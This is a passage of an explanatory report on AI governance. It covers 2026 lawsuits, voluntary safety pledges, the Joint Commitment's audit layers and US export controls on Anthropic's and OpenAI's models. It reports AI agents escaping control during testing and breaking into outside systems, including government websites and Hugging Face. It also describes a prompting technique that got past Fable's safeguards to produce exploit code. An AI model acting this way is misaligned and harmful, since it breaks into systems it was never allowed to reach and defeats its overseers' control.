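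System cards would not have helped either, because developers write them for release and these models were still in testing. The confidential summaries of internal risk would have come closest to helping, but they contain the company's own assessment, and OpenAI had apparently not noticed that its agents were loose.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of inadequate monitoring and of obstructing the investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would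 not give details of every incident. No court has ruled on these claims.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by publicly describing safeguards and monitoring that it did not maintain, and that it ignored its own internal policies. If the argument succeeds, a developer's voluntary statements about safety could become enforceable under ordinary business law, even where no AI law requires them.

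The EU acted sooner. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that officials were asking some of the most advanced developers how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release, but she did not name the companies. A developer that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

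By October the AI Office was also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, which would seem to protect an experiment that went wrong. But it also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.

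New York's law starts in January 2027, so the state has not enforced it yet. Developers can already register, and on 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. In California, Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill with stronger safeguards and "speed limits" on AI development, which would go beyond disclosure by restricting how fast companies may build models (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

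## Company pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

The largest developers had already promised governments much of the disclosure that California, New York and the EU later made compulsory. They made three main sets of promises: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. None carried a penalty, but a company that skipped a safety report after signing was breaking its word to a government rather than only departing from custom.

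### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments they had negotiated with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies pledged to share information about risks with one another and governments, guard unreleased weights, reward people who reported flaws, and have both employees and outsiders try to elicit unwanted behavior from their models. They also pledged to label AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, research risks to society, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

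Much of what the companies pledged was already existing practice. OpenAI had recruited outside testers for GPT-4 and published their findings four months before the pledges. The promised reports were to cover a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on fairness, a list close to the contents of the 2019 model card. The White House text added safety tests to that list, including tests for dangerous capabilities when publishing the results was responsible.

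The security clause also fitted existing practice, because it covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta had published Llama 2 three days before signing, and the clause did not stop the company from publishing the next version.

Under the newer labelling promise, companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks of origin for audio and images, but not for text. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.

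The promises about particular models were narrow. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Several of the newcomers were well behind the leaders and might never have released a model that met the July test. Neither version required a company to report on a cheaper model that was weaker than its flagship, however many people used it.

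Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their pledges. Independent experts would help test models, but the companies would choose the experts, and no agency gained a right to inspect anything.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Biden took a step toward such regulation in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. It is unclear whether the commitments still apply, because California's SB 53 now covers safety reports but not, for example, research on social risks, and the companies did not name anyone to decide when their condition has been met. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a description of the commitments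 from its website, and after a watchdog noticed, the company told reporters that it remained committed to them.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul. Four more signed later. The signatories were more international than the first group and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

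One paragraph of the Seoul text repeats the eight White House promises almost word for word. The rest concerns frontier safety frameworks, which each company promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep a model below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or release the model.

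Anthropic and OpenAI already had such frameworks, and Google DeepMind had published its own four days before the Seoul summit. These three companies' pledges at the summit mostly turned existing policy into a promise to governments. Most of the other companies did not yet have a framework.

Companies promised outsiders slightly more information than in 2023. They agreed to publish how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justified. They also agreed to share further details with their home governments "as appropriate". But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

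Under the Seoul commitments, signatories could also change their approach if they published their reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to release such models. But Anthropic published its reasons, so it can argue that it followed the procedure for changing its approach, even though the change weakened its commitment.

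### How well companies kept the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments of 2023, using a detailed rubric for each commitment and giving credit only for what a company had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The July 2023 signatories averaged about 69% and the September group about 45%. Part of that gap is probably because the September group included firms, such as Adobe and Palantir, whose main business was not building the most powerful models.

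Companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero.

I would be careful with that zero.

The researchers found no public evidence, though a company that guards its weights well has some reason to keep the details private. As a result, nobody relying on the public record could tell a careful company from a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

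In July 2024, a year after companies signed the first pledges, MIT Technology Review found the most progress in red teaming and watermarking and no meaningful progress in transparency or accountability. This is roughly what one would expect from pledges that no one checks. Companies have their own reason to do red teaming because it helps them avoid embarrassing launches, whereas disclosure mostly helps other people.

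Twelve of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

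The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke two thirds of its promises. The study also graded companies' written frameworks, not whether companies followed them. It found that companies generally did not specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, which makes it very hard to show that a company has broken its promise to stop.

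The promise companies kept most often was to publish a document, but those documents were weakest on the content that would have constrained the companies. Broken pledges still gave critics a specific complaint. In 2025, British parliamentarians cited the Seoul pledges in a letter about Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The third set of promises followed a month in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's models had done this to US government websites, among other targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September.

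Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September. Later that month, on the 29th, he hosted the industry's leaders at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. On the same day he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

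The accord fits on one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of "controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems.
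2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If an agent gets out of a test environment, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If it does not, the internal team should find out why, and the outside auditor should catch the fault if the team misses it. The directors are there in case managers know about the fault but would rather not delay a launch to fix it.

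Most of these measures already existed. Companies monitored their models under their safety frameworks and used outside testers, and OpenAI's board had a safety and security committee from 2024. State and EU laws also required some of this work. The new element was a joint promise to connect these measures so that findings reach directors who do not run the company day to day. The explicit promise about hacking was also new, and was a response to the summer's incidents.

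The outside audit has a large gap because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as intended. The company also picks its own auditor, and the four layers do not require publication of the results. California had begun to address part of this problem three weeks earlier, when Governor Newsom signed laws creating state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

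Much also depends on how much power the internal team has. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of a New York Times report from the day of the signing, OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, but executives put the release schedule first. A team that finds faults is of limited use if executives can overrule it, and the accord lets each company decide what "empowering" the team means.

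### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch the culprits. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and so would be the natural federal agency to act against a company that broke a public promise.

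A signed public promise can still have legal consequences that its signatories did not intend. If California wins its case against OpenAI over misleading safety statements, a company that falsely tells customers it has the accord's four layers might face a similar claim.

There has been little public follow-up. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, but the four layers have no deadlines, so a company that has not hired an auditor has not clearly broken its pledge. The assessors OpenAI named in November fit the third layer, although Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators predates the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).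 The force has no evident role in checking whether companies follow the accord.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the developers that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted after King Charles III invited people to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

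The main terms of the three earlier pledges compare as follows.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 20 companies from several countries | 6 American companies |
| Testing | Red teaming for major releases of the most powerful models | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Monitoring in training and after release |
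| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own and promises to stop if it cannot stay below them | None in the four layers |
| What the public receives | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework and an account of how the company applies it | Nothing specified in the four layers |
| Who checks | Nobody named | The company, which shares some details with its home government | An auditor the company chooses, and a committee of its board |
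| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | No end date | Applies whether or not a law requires it |

Between 2023 and 2026, companies made more specific commitments about checks but promised the public less information. The 2026 signatories wrote that their controls and audits would give the public confidence, but outsiders will largely have to trust this claim unless the companies publish the findings.

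### The bill in the Senate

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

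The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and the episode does not show how many senators support it. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing for it, though he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had already failed that month to win unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

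### Preparing for law or replacing it

The people who signed the accord disagreed about what it was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

The earlier pledges give Amodei and Zuckerberg some support. The number of companies with safety frameworks rose from three before Seoul to twelve afterwards. By the time California made such frameworks compulsory, most large developers already had one. The White House text of 2023 described the commitments as a step towards a legal regime. The 2026 signatories were vaguer, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

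In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. On this view, a pledge succeeds if it makes a law unnecessary. He thought the accord left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Political statements on 29 September suggest that critics like him had reason to worry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues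 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

It is harder to show that the accord stopped a law. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and bipartisan Senate talks had stalled before anybody signed, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The accord probably did more to give opponents of a bill something to cite than to change anyone's vote. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 contributed to laws where legislators already wanted to act, but the leaders of Congress did not want to act in September 2026.

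## Government control of access to frontier models, 2026

Without waiting for Congress, the US government gained influence over who could use new AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch to about 20 customers. Both companies had already set up ways to limit their most sensitive capabilities to certain users.

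### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

On 7 April Anthropic let a group of technology and security firms use a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared large AI-driven cyberattacks. Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair or exploit it, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have the model first.

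Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, though Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether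 Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards than Mythos, including classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so it is unclear what changed in those seven days, though Anthropic may have been waiting for the last results.

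The division between the two versions has lasted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version current in late November is limited to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. It has cut the price to $8 and $40, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost, without opening the model to everyone. This suggests that a shortage of computing power is not the main reason for the restriction.

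### OpenAI's approved users

OpenAI took a similar approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. For example, it would write a working attack on a published flaw to check that a repair had succeeded. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable.

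The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak. OpenAI set out these levels at the end of November:

| Level | Who can get it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malware and testing repairs |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models as well, and some specialised cyber models |

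Even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and signing a contract with OpenAI does not secure it. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers.

Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to sign in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to get one. The programme is not available in every region.

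Both companies' programmes are forms of structured access, since customers never receive the weights. In 2020, OpenAI mostly reviewed what a developer planned to build with GPT-3. The 2026 programmes focused more on who the user was, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests.

If the restricted and public versions are the same model, anyone who bypasses the public version's safeguards may gain abilities the company meant only for vetted users. The government acted against Fable because it feared this would happen.

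### The May agreements and the June order

Government testing was voluntary at first, so a bad result did not by itself stop a launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the department to let it test powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

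Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing on 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The final order set the limit at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

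Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer would be able to do three things:

1. Ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a threshold based on classified tests of hacking ability.
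2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Choose those partners together with the government.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. A developer that followed every step would therefore give access first to the government, then to selected organisations, and then to everyone else. The order sets no limit on the second stage.

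It also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days of export controls

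According to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models came out on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

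At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

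Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the withdrawal did little to keep this particular knowledge from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result, and the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's tests to go on.

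On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. So the most permissive version of the model became available again before the public one. That makes sense if the worry was that strangers would get past Fable's safeguards, because officials could approve a short list of known organisations but could not check Fable's users one by one.

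Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts but refused more harmless requests during routine programming. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, stating in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He might have meant the new classifier, but another developer could not have worked out from that word how to avoid the same treatment.

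On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company did not describe any of it as a condition for Fable's return.

### How an export rule reached a hosted model

Export controls govern what American companies may send abroad. Under them, the Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. This is quick because the department does not have to write an industry-wide rule first.

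Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled chip designs to a visiting French colleague would be exporting them to France under this rule.

Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and customers send in text and get text back. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat access to a model as an export of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described both treating a model as a controlled item and treating the provision of access to it as an export as new.

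The letter cited two sources of authority:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second was an odd basis for a worldwide ban. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, and the firm knew of no precedent for using this regulation so broadly.

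A further difficulty was that Commerce's export bureau had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export when the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes propose a law just to clarify existing law.

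Commerce could answer that access to a model lets a rival copy it through distillation. The rival trains its own model on the original's answers to huge numbers of questions, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, a chat with Fable should not count as a controlled release just because a rival could use it for distillation.

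The government's case was strongest for foreign employees who handled the model weights. Yet Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction while Fable was still offline. This supports Transformer's view that officials wanted to stop the public release altogether and used export law because it was available.

One customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with much less reason to decide whether the department had the power to impose them. The department has therefore used that power once, to its full extent, without a court ruling.

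The order also worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. If the company had published Fable's weights, Commerce could only have forbidden further downloads.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June after showing it to the government for a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve customers individually. Officials approved about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the government's request for restrictions followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The administration reportedly thought the delay would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile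 governments could use the model.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, a milder word than "approved". It objected to the arrangement and did not want it to become "the long-term default" because, it said, the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. It had agreed because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

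The model had not reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking, but in the same post the company acknowledged that tests cannot capture every use and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Yet Altman wrote that day that OpenAI had been planning a launch with open access, so the government's request was probably decisive.

On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) treated the GPT-5.6 case as settling whether Anthropic was a special case, a question open since 12 June.

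### The framework that nobody outside may read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would see the details.

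Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered these reports:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either condition.
- Developers submit a model when it is close to ready for launch, for up to 30 days.
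- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

The last item would do more than delay a launch. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, including research on the next model, so a month of restricted use could slow them down. It could also reduce the risk from models like the unreleased OpenAI models whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

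The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

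### Who chooses the first users

Developers limited their riskiest releases before the government stepped in, and they still do, but the government changed who takes part in those decisions.

| | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6, June | Framework, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the first users | Anthropic | OpenAI, subject to government approval | Developer and government together, under the June order |
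| Who decides when others get access | Anthropic | OpenAI, after a government "green light" | Officially the developer |
| What the public knows about the criteria | Anthropic described the kinds of organisation it wanted | Almost nothing | Only what has leaked |

It is unclear how far the shift went. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models. One person expected future releases to need explicit government approval for each partner. The mechanism was to include Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find and repair software flaws.

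A White House official denied this to CNBC and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That was formally true of OpenAI, which had agreed to a request, but it was untrue of Anthropic in June, because that company had received a legal order. The request to OpenAI also carried more weight because it came two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's product off the market.

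### Security, speed and secrecy

The case for government involvement begins with the delay between finding a software flaw and repairing it. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic described checking and repairing them as the new bottleneck. A few weeks' head start for hospitals and power companies could therefore prevent real damage. A company that profits from an early launch is badly placed to decide alone how long others need, and intelligence agencies may know things about foreign hackers that the company does not.

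Supporters can also point to speed. The order took 60 days to produce a framework, while Congress had passed no law after years of debate, and a 30-day voluntary review is less demanding than the approval of a medicine. Opponents of the restrictions also cite speed. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, with performance close to that of Fable and GPT-5.6, David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell their models abroad.

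A short delay seems unlikely to decide that race. Approval for GPT-5.6 took 12 days, and Fable was offline for less than three weeks. Uncertainty may do more harm, since a business cannot easily build a product on a model that might suddenly become unavailable. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cited a Politico report that some in the industry now missed the Biden administration's approach, which Trump had repealed as too burdensome.

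Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called the action against Fable "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on an agreed threshold or formal test. The action also came after the launch, when customers were already relying on the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the order as part of a wider pattern of governing through executive discretion instead of ordinary rules.

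The administration's motives were harder to judge because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". The suspicion that the government was only retaliating against Anthropic weakened when it also limited GPT-5.6, though it did so by request rather than by order.

Because the criteria and the full list of trusted partners are secret, outsiders would have trouble detecting favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gave the hypothetical example of the government naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other party's. It offered no evidence that anything like this had happened. There are good reasons to classify the hacking tests, which could show an attacker what to try, but those reasons do not obviously extend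 to the deadlines, the definitions or a company's right to appeal.

Critics who disagree about most regulation have described the system in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst who had made the same prediction when Trump signed the order wrote that June's events had proved it right. (The Center for American Progress article and *The Many Open Questions* have the same author, Adam Conner, so they count as one voice.)

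### What the developers want instead

On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two weeks later it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score how much new ability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

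OpenAI accepted a repeatable process but did not accept customer-by-customer approval as a permanent arrangement. Both companies were present when officials presented the framework. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were also present, according to the AI Now Institute.

Smaller developers were mostly outside the government review process. Nolan reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would treat a review as a seal of approval and prefer closed models that had been reviewed. Exclusion could also help them, because a company that skips the review can launch sooner. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers learn that a model has passed, and the order does not require anyone to tell them.

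Leaving out open-weight models weakens the security argument as well. Officials can ask OpenAI to wait, but they have no similar influence over Moonshot, and attackers can download its models. Defenders keep their head start only until somebody publishes comparable weights. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all develop AI models, were among the first users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a sound reason to include them, since billions of people use their software, but early access also let their engineers work with the strongest model available months before engineers at start-ups could.

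Some members of Congress want the decision made openly. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided it discloses the decision and courts can review it. This is close to Anthropic's position, although the Center expresses distrust of this administration far more openly.

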